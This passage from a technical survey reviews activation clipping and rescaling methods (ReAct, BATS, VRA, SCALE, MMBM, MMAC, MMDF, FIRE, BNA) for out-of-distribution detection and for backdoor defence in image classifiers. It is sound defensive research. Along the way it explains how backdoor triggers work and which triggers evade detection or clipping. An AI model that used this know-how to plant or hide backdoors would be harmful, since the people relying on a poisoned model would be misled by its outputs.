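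Clipping the top 1% of activations does not reduce accuracy and achieves about half of the possible improvement in detection. The best setting for detection reduces accuracy by 1.33 percentage points. Setting the clipping threshold below the 80th percentile removes so much of the signal from familiar inputs that detection becomes worse than with no clipping.

A detector can avoid clipping's loss of accuracy by using the clipped activations only to decide whether to accept an input, then classifying accepted inputs with the original activations. A defence that has to correct a backdoored prediction cannot do this, because the original activations still contain the trigger's effect.

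### BATS: an interval for each feature

A shared ceiling does not account for differences between neurons. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced BATS, which gives each feature its own interval. BATS uses each channel's location β and scale |γ| from batch normalisation to clip the normalised value to between β − λ|γ| and β + λ|γ| before the ReLU. The defender has to choose only λ.

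BATS also has a different rationale from ReAct. Zhu and colleagues argue that extreme values are too rare in training for a classifier to handle them well. Clipping these values makes the scores of familiar inputs less variable, so the threshold is easier to set. Zhu and colleagues do not assume that unfamiliar inputs produce larger activations, and in one of their networks a set of unfamiliar pictures produced smaller ones.

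For a Gaussian feature, clipping multiplies the variance by

C(λ) = 2Φ(λ) − 1 − 2λφ(λ) + 2λ²(1 − Φ(λ))

BATS uses λ = 1.25 for ResNet-50, which clips 21% of a Gaussian feature's values and cuts its variance by 34%. Clipping also distorts the feature. When the lower limit is negative, it has no effect after the ReLU, and the mean falls by the amount given by ReAct's symmetric formula with a = λ, about 5% of a standard deviation. A smaller λ reduces the variance further but distorts the feature more.

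On the same four unfamiliar datasets, BATS had an average FPR95 of 27.11% with ResNet-50, compared with 32.22% for ReAct and 58.16% for the energy score alone. Most of the advantage over ReAct came from Textures, where FPR95 was 51.31% with ReAct and 38.90% with BATS. The two methods performed almost equally on Places. Clipping the output of the last block gave nearly all of the benefit, and clipping all four blocks lowered the average only to 26.12%.

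The best λ depends on which unfamiliar inputs the network receives. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and λ = 3, BATS raised FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet images from 15.18% to 17.75%. Setting λ to 8 would have lowered it to 15.10%, but a defender cannot tune λ for inputs they have not yet seen.

BATS can also work without batch normalisation. Zhu and colleagues estimated each feature's mean and standard deviation from 1,500 training images and clipped the feature at one standard deviation from its mean. This lowered FPR95 in a vision transformer from 32.22% to 25.31%. In a DenseNet-121, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 71.96% to 72.05%, but this was with λ = 3, a much looser interval than the λ = 1.25 used for detection with that network.

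### VRA: lowering both ends and raising the middle

ReAct and BATS both start from an assumption about which values are harmful. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, instead derived the best function g for separating familiar from unfamiliar activations. It should make the average of g(z) as much higher on familiar inputs as possible, while changing familiar activations as little as possible. They minimise

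E_in[(g(z) − z)²] − 2κ(E_in[g(z)] − E_out[g(z)])

where E_in and E_out are averages over familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and κ sets how much separation counts. Each value of z can be treated separately. Setting the derivative with respect to g(z) to zero gives

g(z) = z + κ(1 − p_out(z)/p_in(z))

where p_in and p_out show how common the value z is on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The function lowers values that are more common on unfamiliar inputs and raises the rest. In ImageNet networks, Xu and colleagues found that this meant lowering both very small and very large activations and raising those in between.

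A defender does not know p_out, so VRA approximates the shape. It sets values below a lower threshold l to zero, replaces values above an upper threshold u with u, and leaves values in between unchanged. A variant, VRA+, adds a constant to the values in between. Each feature has its own thresholds, taken from percentiles of its clean activations. On CIFAR-10, the chosen percentiles were the 60th and 95th, so VRA set more than half of each feature's clean values to zero.

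An example shows how the methods differ. In this example, five features each have a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and are roughly Gaussian. ReAct's 90th percentile is then 1.64, and BATS with λ = 1.25 gives the interval from 0.375 to 1.625, so their upper bounds are almost equal. VRA here uses the 50th and 95th percentiles, which are 1.0 and 1.82, and VRA+ adds 0.3. The left-hand column lists the values an unfamiliar input produces.

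| Original | ReAct | BATS | VRA | VRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 6.0 | 1.64 | 1.625 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| **Sum: 9.8** | **5.44** | **5.6** | **4.52** | **5.12** |

If every feature has a weight of 1 in the top logit, the sum of the features approximates the energy score. A familiar input with the values 0.7, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 has a sum of 6.0. Without clipping, the unfamiliar input has a higher sum, so it looks more familiar. ReAct and BATS leave the familiar sum at 6.0, VRA lowers it to 5.3 and VRA+ raises it to 6.5. All four methods give the familiar input the higher sum, and VRA+ produces the largest gap.

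On the ImageNet ResNet-50, average FPR95 was 25.49% with VRA and 23.31% with VRA+, compared with 31.43% with ReAct. The gap was much wider on VGG-16, where ReAct worsened FPR95 from 54.33% without clipping to 67.81%, while VRA improved it to 32.99%. The ideal function, with p_in and p_out estimated from all the test data, would have reduced the ResNet-50 figure to 3.50%. This limit isn't achievable in practice, but it shows how much detection performance a defender loses by not knowing what unfamiliar inputs look like.

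### Rescaling instead of clipping

Later methods mostly rescale activations. ASH, from 2023, sets small activations to zero and enlarges the rest, and SCALE, from 2024, enlarges all of them. As Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain, SCALE multiplies an input's whole feature vector by exp(r), where

r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of those above a chosen percentile)

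The ratio is small when a few activations dominate. In the example above, if only the largest of the five values is above the percentile, r is 9.8/6.0 = 1.63 for the unfamiliar input and 6.0/1.5 = 4 for the familiar one. SCALE multiplies the first by about 5 and the second by about 55, so the familiar input now scores far higher.

SCALE multiplies all features by the same positive number, which cannot change which logit is largest, apart from the effect of the biases. Clean accuracy therefore stays almost unchanged, but SCALE also cannot correct a wrong prediction. If a trigger gives the target class the largest logit before rescaling, that class will normally still have the largest logit afterwards.

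SCALE also depends on non-negative activations. Many recent networks produce negative activations as well, and these cancel positive ones in the sums. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) compared the methods and their own, RAS, on a broader set of unfamiliar images, including some that closely resemble the training classes. RAS sorts an input's activations by size and replaces each with the average value at that rank on familiar inputs, so every input ends up with the same set of values in a different order. The table gives average FPR95 in per cent.

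| Training data and network | Energy alone | ReAct | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.24 | 51.12 | 71.77 | 40.16 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50.46 | 42.46 | 34.02 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 93.29 | 64.06 | 76.53 | 45.29 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 88.48 | 66.15 | 89.52 | 55.19 |

SCALE is best in ResNet-50, whose features are never negative. ReAct holds up better in ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, where features can be negative. ASH fails more badly there. *CORE* (2026) describes ASH as close to chance on a vision transformer, and in Guglielmo and Masana's tests one version of it had an AUROC of 22.68%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

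The CIFAR-10 row shows a limit of ReAct's premise. Guglielmo and Masana found that unfamiliar inputs gave weaker top activations than familiar ones in that network, but stronger ones in the ImageNet ResNet-50. ReAct's ceiling made detection slightly worse in the CIFAR-10 network and better in the ImageNet one. A version of RAS that only lowers values above the familiar average for their rank still raised AUROC in the CIFAR-10 network by an average of 1.53 percentage points. The full method both raises and lowers values, and it reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.21 percentage points in eight networks.

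Kim and colleagues fix SCALE by using absolute values in both sums. For features of 3, 2, −2 and −2.5, again counting only the largest value as above the percentile, the ratio r changes from 0.5/3 to 9.5/3. They then lower r for inputs where many features lower the predicted class's score, which is more common for unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their method matches or beats shaping methods that need training data, though it uses none.

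Other recent methods use additional information in the score. *AdaSCALE* (2025) adjusts SCALE's percentile for each input. According to *Catalyst* (2026), it slightly changes a few pixels and measures how far the strongest activations move, since they move more for unfamiliar inputs. Catalyst combines its own scaling factor with ReAct's clipping. On CIFAR-100, this combination had an average FPR95 of 39.46%, compared with 58.42% for AdaSCALE. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines shaping with a measure of distance from familiar features and improves on SCALE by 4.91 percentage points. Its shaping part alone did poorly on Textures, the dataset where ReAct had also gained least.

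Clipping may not transfer well beyond images. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) applied ReAct at the 90th percentile to networks that interpret brain signals. It found a significant improvement for only one detection method on one dataset.

### Amplification and attenuation against adversarial inputs

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, adapted scaling to adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered very slightly to cause a wrong answer. Their module, A3, sits late in the network and learns alongside it. SCALE's percentile cut-off would be a problem here, because it has no usable slope. Attacks that follow slopes would then fail in testing without the network being any safer. A3 therefore learns a mask that selects some of the channels, and computes

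f = ln(1 + s₂)/ln(1 + s₁)

where s₁ is the total size of all activations and s₂ the total size of those in selected channels. If s₁ = 999 and s₂ = 99, f is two thirds. Attenuation multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f, or one third, and the others by f, or two thirds. Amplification multiplies them by 1 + f and 2 − f instead. The network uses amplified activations only in training, as examples of what to avoid, and answers from the attenuated ones. Attenuation never enlarges an activation, but it does not set a ceiling either.

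The tests included a ResNet-18 trained on adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 images. Under AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks, A3 raised the network's accuracy from 44.28% to 47.28%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.04% to 84.37%. Under a weaker attack, the gain was 9.54 percentage points, so results from weak attacks make the method look better than it is.

Gonçalves and colleagues also tried setting channels to zero instead of attenuating them. Zeroing the channels outside the mask cut clean accuracy to 32.40%, and zeroing those inside it gave 46.55% accuracy under AutoAttack. Switching the module off after training gave 46.72%, so most of the improvement came from training with A3 and only about half a percentage point from rescaling the activations at test time.

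## Upper bounds learned for each neuron: MMBM, MMAC and MMDF

FitAct learns a bound for each neuron to limit the effect of hardware faults. MMBM, MMAC and MMDF, three defences from one research group, also learn a bound for each neuron, but use it to weaken backdoors. This is harder because the activations a backdoor trigger causes are much closer to the normal range than those caused by a flipped exponent bit. The defender has downloaded a trained classifier, has some clean images but none of the training data, and does not know whether the network contains a backdoor.

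### Why backdoors inflate activations and margins

All three defences build on the observation in *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang et al., 2022) that networks overfit to backdoor triggers. A trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, while the ordinary features of a class vary widely. Photographs of birds, for example, show different species from different angles. Training therefore increases the activations that support the target class until the trigger outweighs everything else in the image, and it also lowers the scores of the other classes.

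Both effects enlarge the margin, which is the score for one class minus the highest score for any other. Wang and colleagues give a short argument for a linear classifier, where class c has the score w_c · x. Suppose the classifier gives every training image its label with a margin of at least τ. The attacker takes a clean image x of class s, adds a trigger v, and labels the result t. Then

(w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ

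(w_t − w_s) · (x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines cancels x:

(w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ

The trigger has to undo a margin of τ and create another in the opposite direction. This is only a lower limit, and clean classes could have equally large margins, so the argument depends on measurements.

To measure a class's largest possible margin, the defender searches the space of all images:

r_c = max over x of [g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)]

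Here g_c is the logit of class c. The search uses gradient ascent, starting from random pixels and repeatedly changing them to raise the margin. It needs no clean images or guess about the trigger. In a toy problem with three classes of 500 points each, 10 poisoned points were enough to give the target class an abnormally large maximum margin, and 100 made the difference more obvious.

The MM-BD detector runs 30 searches per class and keeps the largest result. It then fits a gamma distribution H to the margins of all K classes except the highest one, r_max, and computes

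p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1)

A value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a backdoor. With ten classes, this requires r_max to exceed about 99.4% of the fitted distribution. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 91.3% of the backdoored networks but also flagged 11.3% of the clean ones, partly because it fits the distribution to only nine margins. Severe class imbalance in the training data also causes false alarms, because a clean network can be overconfident about a very common class.

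### MMBM: the smallest bounds that keep accuracy

The same paper introduces MMBM, which tries to disable the backdoor by replacing each activation a with min(a, z), where z is the bound for that neuron or feature map. The aim is to find the smallest bounds that leave the network accurate enough:

minimise Σ_l ‖z_l‖, subject to clean-set accuracy ≥ π

The list z_l contains the bounds of layer l, and ‖z_l‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The accuracy floor π is 0.95.

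Gradient descent cannot work with this constraint directly, because accuracy changes only when an image switches class and is flat in between. MMBM therefore minimises a Lagrangian, which combines a smooth substitute for the constraint with the penalty on the bounds:

L(Z, λ) = average of [ḡ_c(x; Z) − g_c(x)]² + λ Σ_l ‖z_l‖

Z stands for all the bounds, ḡ_c is the logit of class c in the clipped network, and the average runs over all clean images and all classes. Minimising the squared difference keeps the clipped network's logits close to the original ones. Training on the correct labels instead would keep raising the score of the right class and could overfit to the few clean images. Matching logits also gives the optimiser ten target values per CIFAR-10 image instead of a single label. The method assumes the backdoor has left the logits of clean images almost unchanged.

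An example with one neuron shows how the two parts of the objective balance. Suppose the neuron has a weight of 2 in one logit. Among 50 clean images, one produces an activation of 3.0 and the rest stay below 1.5. For a bound z between 1.5 and 3, the average squared change in the logit is 0.08(3 − z)² and the penalty is λz. Their sum is smallest at z = 3 − 6.25λ, which is 2.375 for λ = 0.1 and 1.75 for λ = 0.2. A triggered activation of 6.0 would add 12 to the logit without a bound, but adds 4.75 with the first bound and 3.5 with the second.

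MMBM adjusts λ automatically. It starts with λ = 0.1 and every bound at 100, high enough that nothing is clipped. After each gradient step, it checks the clipped network's accuracy on the clean images. If the accuracy is at least 95%, it multiplies λ by a constant α greater than 1, which tightens the bounds. Otherwise it divides λ by α, and the logit-matching term raises the bounds again.

The penalty affects layers unevenly, as Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, a survey of backdoor defences. It does not adjust for the number of channels in a network or the usual size of each layer's activations. If a layer has n equal bounds, the penalty's gradient with respect to each one is λ/√n. That is 0.125λ for 64 channels and 0.044λ for 512, so bounds fall more slowly in wide layers. The gradient is also the same whether the bounds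 are near 1 or near 100, although a step of 0.1 matters far more when they are near 1. Adjusting λ cannot correct this imbalance because it scales the penalty by the same factor in every layer.

### A faint trigger spread over the whole image

Wang and colleagues tested MMBM on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, bounding only the first, fifth and ninth convolutional layers. For triggers confined to a pixel or a small patch, MMBM reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to between 1.8% and 12.2% with 20 clean images per class, and to at most 2.4% with 500. Clean accuracy for these triggers fell from 91–92% to 87.2–90.8%.

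The exception was the chessboard trigger, which brightens every second pixel by 3/255 in a chessboard pattern, too faintly for a person to notice. MMBM left attack success at more than 99% with 20 images per class and at 53% to 55% with 500.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues fitted the bounds in one of these networks twice, once on clean images and once on triggered images with the attacker's label. The bounds from triggered images show how high the activations must be for the trigger to work. Some neurons needed much higher bounds for a patch trigger than for clean images, while the bounds for the chessboard trigger were much closer to the clean ones. They conclude that the faint chessboard trigger probably works by moderately changing the activations of many neurons.

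Many small changes can have as much effect as one large change. Raising one activation from 1.0 to 6.0 with a weight of 2 adds 10 to the target logit. Raising 100 activations by 0.05 each, with the same weight, also adds 10. If those neurons have a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean images, each shift is a tenth of a standard deviation. A bound three standard deviations above the mean would almost never affect them, and bounds tight enough to remove the shift would also reduce ordinary activations.

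The MM-BD detector found the chessboard backdoor in 87% to 90% of the infected CIFAR-10 networks, because the maximum margin was abnormal even though no individual activation stood out. A penalty on the margin should therefore work against backdoors that a penalty on the size of the bounds doesn't affect.

### MMAC: penalising the margin directly

MMAC, short for maximum-margin activation clipping, keeps the logit-matching term and changes the penalty. In their later paper, Wang and colleagues minimise

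L(Z, λ) = average of [ḡ_c(x; Z) − g_c(x)]² + (λ / JK) Σ_c Σ_j M_cj(Z)

where K is the number of classes and M_cj is the largest margin that search number j finds for class c in the clipped network:

M_cj(Z) = max over x of [ḡ_c(x; Z) − max over k ≠ c of ḡ_k(x; Z)]

The method runs J searches per class because gradient ascent can stop at different peaks, and a backdoor may produce several large margins. The sum covers every class, so the defender does not need to know which one the attacker chose.

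The effect on an individual bound is easiest to see in the last hidden layer. The clipped margin between class c and its closest rival k is

Σ_i (w_ci − w_ki) × min(a_i, z_i) + b_c − b_k

where w_ci is the weight of neuron i in the logit of class c. If a_i exceeds z_i, lowering z_i by 0.1 reduces the margin by 0.1 × (w_ci − w_ki). With weights of 2 and −1 the reduction is 0.3, and with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 it is only 0.01. If the neuron favours the rival class, lowering its bound increases the margin. MMAC therefore mainly tightens the bounds that hold down a large margin, whereas MMBM's penalty would pull equally on equal bounds in the same layer.

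The algorithm alternates between two optimisations:

1. Set every bound to 1 and λ to a small number such as 0.1.
2. For each class, create J images of random pixels and change them by gradient ascent until they reach a peak in the clipped network's margin for that class.
3. Keep these images fixed and take a gradient step that lowers L by changing the bounds.
4. Measure the clipped network's accuracy on the clean images. Multiply λ by α if the accuracy is at least π, and divide it by α if not.
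5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and return to step 2 every few rounds, since new bounds move the peaks.

With α = 1.5, for example, two successful checks would raise λ from 0.1 to 0.225, and a failed check would then lower it to 0.15. Starting the bounds at 1 probably clips many ordinary activations at first. The paper also suggests starting from the largest activations on clean images, which would avoid this.

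*Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023) uses J = 50 searches per class on CIFAR-10, the same as the number of clean images in each class. The optimisation stops when L changes by less than 10^−4 between rounds, or after 300 rounds.

They also apply the margin penalty to networks that overfit without any attack, because of class imbalance or too much training. They replace the logit-matching term with the ordinary training loss on the correct labels, because the original logits are part of the problem in these networks. This substantially improved accuracy on clean test images. The result is consistent with the detector's false alarms, since ordinary overfitting can also produce an unusually large margin.

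### MMDF: comparing the two networks

Clipping can shrink a triggered image's margin without reversing the decision. MMDF, the maximum-margin defence framework, uses the size of the reduction as evidence. It runs each test image through the original and the clipped network and computes

S = (original margin of class c*) − (clipped margin of class c*)

where c* is the original network's prediction. Clean images should have an S near zero. The defender fits a Gaussian to the values of S on the clean set and flags any image for which such a large S would have a probability below 0.005, which means about 2.58 standard deviations above the mean. MMDF also flags an image if the two networks predict different classes.

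MMDF returns the original network's prediction for an unflagged image. For a flagged image, it returns either no prediction or the clipped network's highest-scoring class other than c*.

In the earlier example, a trigger raised the target logit to 13 and clipping cut it to 6. This was still 1 above the true class's logit of 5, so clipping alone left the image misclassified. The margin fell from 8 to 1, so S = 7. If S has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean images, the threshold is about 1.6. MMDF therefore flags the image, rules out the target class and gives the correct answer.

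Ruling out c* also means that flagging a clean image the original network classified correctly always produces a wrong answer. With the patch trigger, MMDF lowered clean accuracy by 2.21 percentage points. Unflagged images keep their original answers, so MMDF must have flagged at least 2.21% of the clean test images. The margin test alone should flag 0.5%. The rest may come from disagreements between the networks or from a poorly fitting Gaussian.

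### Results on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues compared the three defences on six kinds of trigger, with 50 clean images per class. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent. The patch trigger replaces a 3 × 3 square, as in BadNets, and the blended patch is a fainter version. WaNet slightly warps the image, and the input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image. The clean-label attack poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so all the labels are correct.

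| Trigger | No defence | MMBM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 99.26 | 81.77 | 26.19 | 0.45 |
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.41 | 1.49 | 2.21 | 0.09 |
| Blended patch | 95.08 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 1.24 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 96.25 | 9.85 | 4.24 | 2.66 |
| Input-aware | 94.26 | 1.57 | 1.70 | 3.37 |
| Clean-label | 94.13 | 1.79 | 1.74 | 0.01 |

MMAC clearly improves on MMBM for the chessboard and the warp, which both cover the whole image. For the others, the simpler MMBM is about as good or slightly better. MMAC's chessboard result varies widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 36.49 percentage points, so the average of 26.19% combines successes with serious failures.

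MMDF has the lowest rate for every trigger except the input-aware one. It uses the original network's prediction for unflagged images, so a triggered image that isn't flagged is normally assigned to the attacker's class. MMAC always uses the clipped network and can still classify such an image correctly.

The chessboard result looks less impressive on source accuracy, which was 14.19% with MMBM, 52.12% with MMAC and 67.35% with MMDF. With MMDF, nearly a third of the triggered images were therefore classified as neither the target nor the true class. For the other triggers, MMDF's source accuracy was between 80.81% and 86.92%.

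These figures partly address another objection from Dunnett and colleagues, who noted that the MM-BD paper never showed whether clipping restores the correct class. MMBM had a source accuracy of 86.53% with the patch trigger, close to its clean accuracy of 89.12%, but it restored very few images with the chessboard trigger.

Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points with MMBM, 1.7 to 3.9 with MMAC and 1.4 to 3.9 with MMDF. These ranges include networks without a backdoor, for which MMAC caused the largest loss, from 91.41% to 87.47%. The accuracy floor largely explains the size of the losses, because a network with 91.4% accuracy would drop to about 87% if it still classified correctly only 95% of the images it had got right.

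Defences that retrain the network achieved higher source accuracy on the chessboard. I-BAU, for example, searches for small changes to the clean images that cause errors and trains the network to resist them. With 100 clean images per class, it reduced the chessboard's success rate to 3.16% and raised source accuracy to 84.59%, compared with 67.35% for MMDF. But 35.59% of clean-label attacks still succeeded against I-BAU, compared with less than 2% against each of the three clipping methods. Wang and colleagues suggest that combining clipping with some retraining could raise source accuracy.

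### Other networks, datasets and attack settings

The same objective can also learn the lower bounds that a network with leaky ReLUs needs. In a ResNet-18 with leaky ReLUs and a patch backdoor, MMAC reduced attack success from 99.98% to 4.77%, and MMDF reduced it to 0.01%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.96% to 87.16% with MMAC and to 90.07% with MMDF.

On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the defences had only five clean images per class. MMAC and MMDF both reduced the success rates of the patch and blended triggers to below 1%. The chessboard trigger's success rate averaged 19.12% with MMAC and 17.95% with MMDF, with standard deviations above 30 points across five networks. That spread would arise if the backdoor survived almost intact in one network and nearly disappeared in the other four. MMDF's second test added little, although it had nearly eliminated the same trigger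 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from about 95% to between 90% and 92%.

MMAC is less effective against attacks on a single source class. When the chessboard pattern on CIFAR-10 redirected images from only one class to another, 57.96% of attacks still succeeded with MMAC and 4.56% with MMDF. When every class was a target for another class, the rates were 2.42% with MMAC and 9.95% with MMDF. In that setting, the MM-BD detector has no clean classes for comparison, which clipping does not require.

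Because of its searches, MMAC took about 274 seconds to process one ResNet-18, compared with 25 seconds for MMBM. The searches run only once for each network, and afterwards clipping requires one comparison per activation. MMDF runs every test image through two networks, which roughly doubles the computation. MMAC partly resisted an attacker who trained the backdoor to stay within MMAC's bounds.

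### Later tests of the margin signal

The maximum margin does not always reveal a backdoor. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes an attack, separate from the chessboard trigger above, that computes its trigger from a formula without using the victim's data and leaves all labels correct. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports a maximum margin of 5.03 for the target class and 4.73 to 5.96 for the other classes. The MM-BD detector gave p = 0.99, so it did not detect the backdoor. MMAC limits the margins of all classes and might still weaken such an attack, but these margins give no reason to expect its penalty to concentrate on the target class.

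The signal also depends on the network's design. *ArcGen* (2025) tested how well the MM-BD detector separates ImageNet classifiers with patch backdoors from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 for one design and between 0.47 and 0.53 for several others. The original margin search has no way to use clean images. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) adds a penalty based on them and reports significantly better detection.

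Some later defences keep either the margin or the bounds. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) uses a margin constraint to separate the backdoor class from the others, then removes the channels that contribute to the backdoor instead of bounding them. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) applies bounds to networks whose neurons output only zeros and ones. Because a trigger cannot push these outputs above one, the method keeps each neuron's input between a lower and an upper bound. *PAD-FT* (2024) reuses MMBM's objective with images that it selects from the poisoned training set.

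### FIRE: subtracting the trigger's direction

Another approach undoes the trigger's average effect on a layer. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, found that a trigger often shifts a layer's activations in nearly the same direction for every image. Their method, FIRE, estimates this direction b and replaces the activations h with h − b. In the example of 100 neurons that each rise by 0.05, subtracting 0.05 from each removes the trigger's whole contribution of 10 to the target logit, even though every activation is within its normal range.

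To test the idea under ideal conditions, the researchers added known triggers to 100 images, averaged the difference between the triggered and clean activations, and subtracted this average at one of five points in the network. In 10 of the 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network, subtracting at the best point brought source accuracy to within one percentage point of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, when the trigger was a picture blended over the whole image, source accuracy rose from 0.18% to 92.97%, compared with a clean accuracy of 93.57%. The best point depended on the attack, with input-aware triggers needing a late layer and the blended picture an early one.

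A defender normally has no such pairs, so FIRE uses a separate detector to flag suspicious images and estimates the direction in two ways. It subtracts the average activations of clean images from those of flagged images, and it compares each flagged image with a blurred and recoloured copy, because these changes tend to damage the trigger more than the rest of the picture. It averages the two estimates and updates them with each flagged image. For each new image, it tries the layers in order and returns the first prediction that differs from the original.

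The first corrections are often poor. With the patch trigger on the same network, source accuracy rose from 22.56% for the first flagged image to 86.22% for the tenth. For the tenth image, it was 64.00% with the blended picture and 71.44% with WaNet. If one in five flagged images was actually clean, source accuracy for the tenth image fell by an average of 4.25 percentage points.

Ahlers and colleagues compared FIRE with ZIP, which uses an image generator to clean the input, and ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads its edges. By the tenth image, FIRE beat ZIP in all 21 combinations and took about 12 to 26 milliseconds per image, while ZIP took at least 1.4 seconds. ShrinkPad was faster than both and sometimes more accurate than FIRE.

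The FIRE paper describes MMAC as needing compute-intensive optimisation at deployment, but it does not measure MMAC or compare FIRE with activation clipping. The published figures allow only a rough comparison, since the networks and attack settings differ. On CIFAR-10, MMDF's source accuracy was 86.01% for the patch trigger, 85.02% for WaNet and 80.81% for the input-aware attack. FIRE's corresponding figures for the tenth flagged image were 86.22%, 71.44% and 72.11%. MMDF also detects triggered images itself, while FIRE's figures apply only once another detector has flagged them. MMAC's 274 seconds of preparation average less than 3 milliseconds per image if the network classifies 100,000 images.

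## Shifting, rescaling and clipping to match clean activations: BNA

FIRE corrects a trigger's average effect on a layer, but not its effect on the spread of the activations. BNA (batch normalisation alteration) corrects both, one neuron at a time, and its general form can also clip the tails. Li and colleagues designed it for a defender who has a trained classifier and a small set of clean images. The defender first reconstructs the trigger and then measures its effect on each neuron, whereas clipping methods such as MMAC set bounds without any knowledge of the trigger.

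A trigger has a large effect only in a network that has learned the backdoor. Li and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the last hidden layer's activations for CIFAR-10 images with and without a patch. The divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.0022 in a clean ResNet-18 and 0.3211 in a backdoored one. If the defender can make the activations for triggered images follow the clean distribution, the later layers should assign those images to their true classes.

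### Turning triggered activations back into clean ones

BNA applies the shift, rescaling and clip introduced earlier to each neuron's activation z:

h(z) = max(min((z − μ)/σ, ω), ν)

The defender applies h to triggered inputs and passes the result straight to the next layer, so the location μ and the scale σ have to turn the triggered distribution into the clean one. They are therefore not the mean and standard deviation of the clean activations.

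Suppose a neuron's clean activations have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the trigger changes these to 6.0 and 0.6. Dividing by σ has to reduce the deviation from 0.6 to 0.5, so σ is 1.2. The corrected mean, (6.0 − μ)/1.2, has to equal 1.0, so μ is 4.8. In general,

σ = (triggered deviation)/(clean deviation)

μ = (triggered mean) − σ × (clean mean)

Using the clean mean and deviation for μ and σ would move the triggered mean from 6.0 to 10, further from its proper value.

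The table shows the correction applied to several activations, first without limits and then with a lower limit ν of 0 and an upper limit ω of 2.5.

| Activation | Typical of | Shifted and rescaled | With limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | average triggered input | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6.6 | triggered input, one deviation higher | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8.4 | rare triggered input | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | average clean input | −3.2 | 0 |
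| 2.0 | clean input, two deviations higher | −2.3 | 0 |

A plain cap at 2.5 would reduce all three triggered values to 2.5. BNA preserves the difference between 6.0 and 6.6, which may help later layers recognise the true class. The limits apply to corrected values, so ω = 2.5 affects only activations above 4.8 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 7.8.

The last two rows show that a correction which repairs triggered inputs also distorts clean ones, so a defender cannot use it on every input.

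### Reconstructing the trigger

The defender has no triggered images and has to estimate the trigger from clean ones. For every ordered pair of classes (90 in CIFAR-10), a search finds the smallest pattern that makes the network classify images of the first class as the second. A backdoor is a shortcut to the target class, so the patterns for the pairs it affects are unusually small.

Li and colleagues score each pair by the reciprocal of its pattern's size. They flag a pair if its score differs from the median of all the scores by more than seven times the MAD. For each target class among the flagged pairs, they then estimate one trigger from the clean images of all its source classes together.

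This second estimate can also help identify false detections. In one attack that redirected every class to the next, the detector flagged both class 0 and class 8 as sources for class 1, although only class 0 was. The estimated patterns had sizes of 3.02 and 7.95, but a single pattern that worked for both classes needed a size of 27.18, much larger than expected if they shared one small trigger. Li and colleagues therefore kept the pair with the smaller pattern and discarded the other.

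In *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021) argue that the estimated trigger should activate the same neurons in the deep layers as the real one, even though the two may look quite different. In six attacks on CIFAR-10, the estimated triggers made the network assign 93.5% to 100% of images to the target class, about as many as the real triggers did.

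Two patterns with similar success rates could still reach the same class through different neurons. A second experiment gives better evidence that the activations match. The researchers modelled the last hidden layer's activations on images with the estimated trigger, then used these models to recognise images with the real one. This detected between 94.5% and nearly 100% of the triggered images and flagged no clean images of the target class.

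### Matching the histograms

Li and colleagues expect clean and triggered activations to have different, non-Gaussian shapes. Matching the mean and deviation may then not be enough, so the fit compares whole histograms:

1. Run the clean images of the source classes through the original network and sort each neuron's activations into intervals 0.1 wide.
2. Add the estimated trigger to the same images, run them through the network with the current corrections in place, and sort the results into the same intervals.
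3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the distance between the two histograms, summed over neurons and layers.

Correcting an early layer changes the activations that reach later layers, so the fits for those layers have to account for the earlier corrections.

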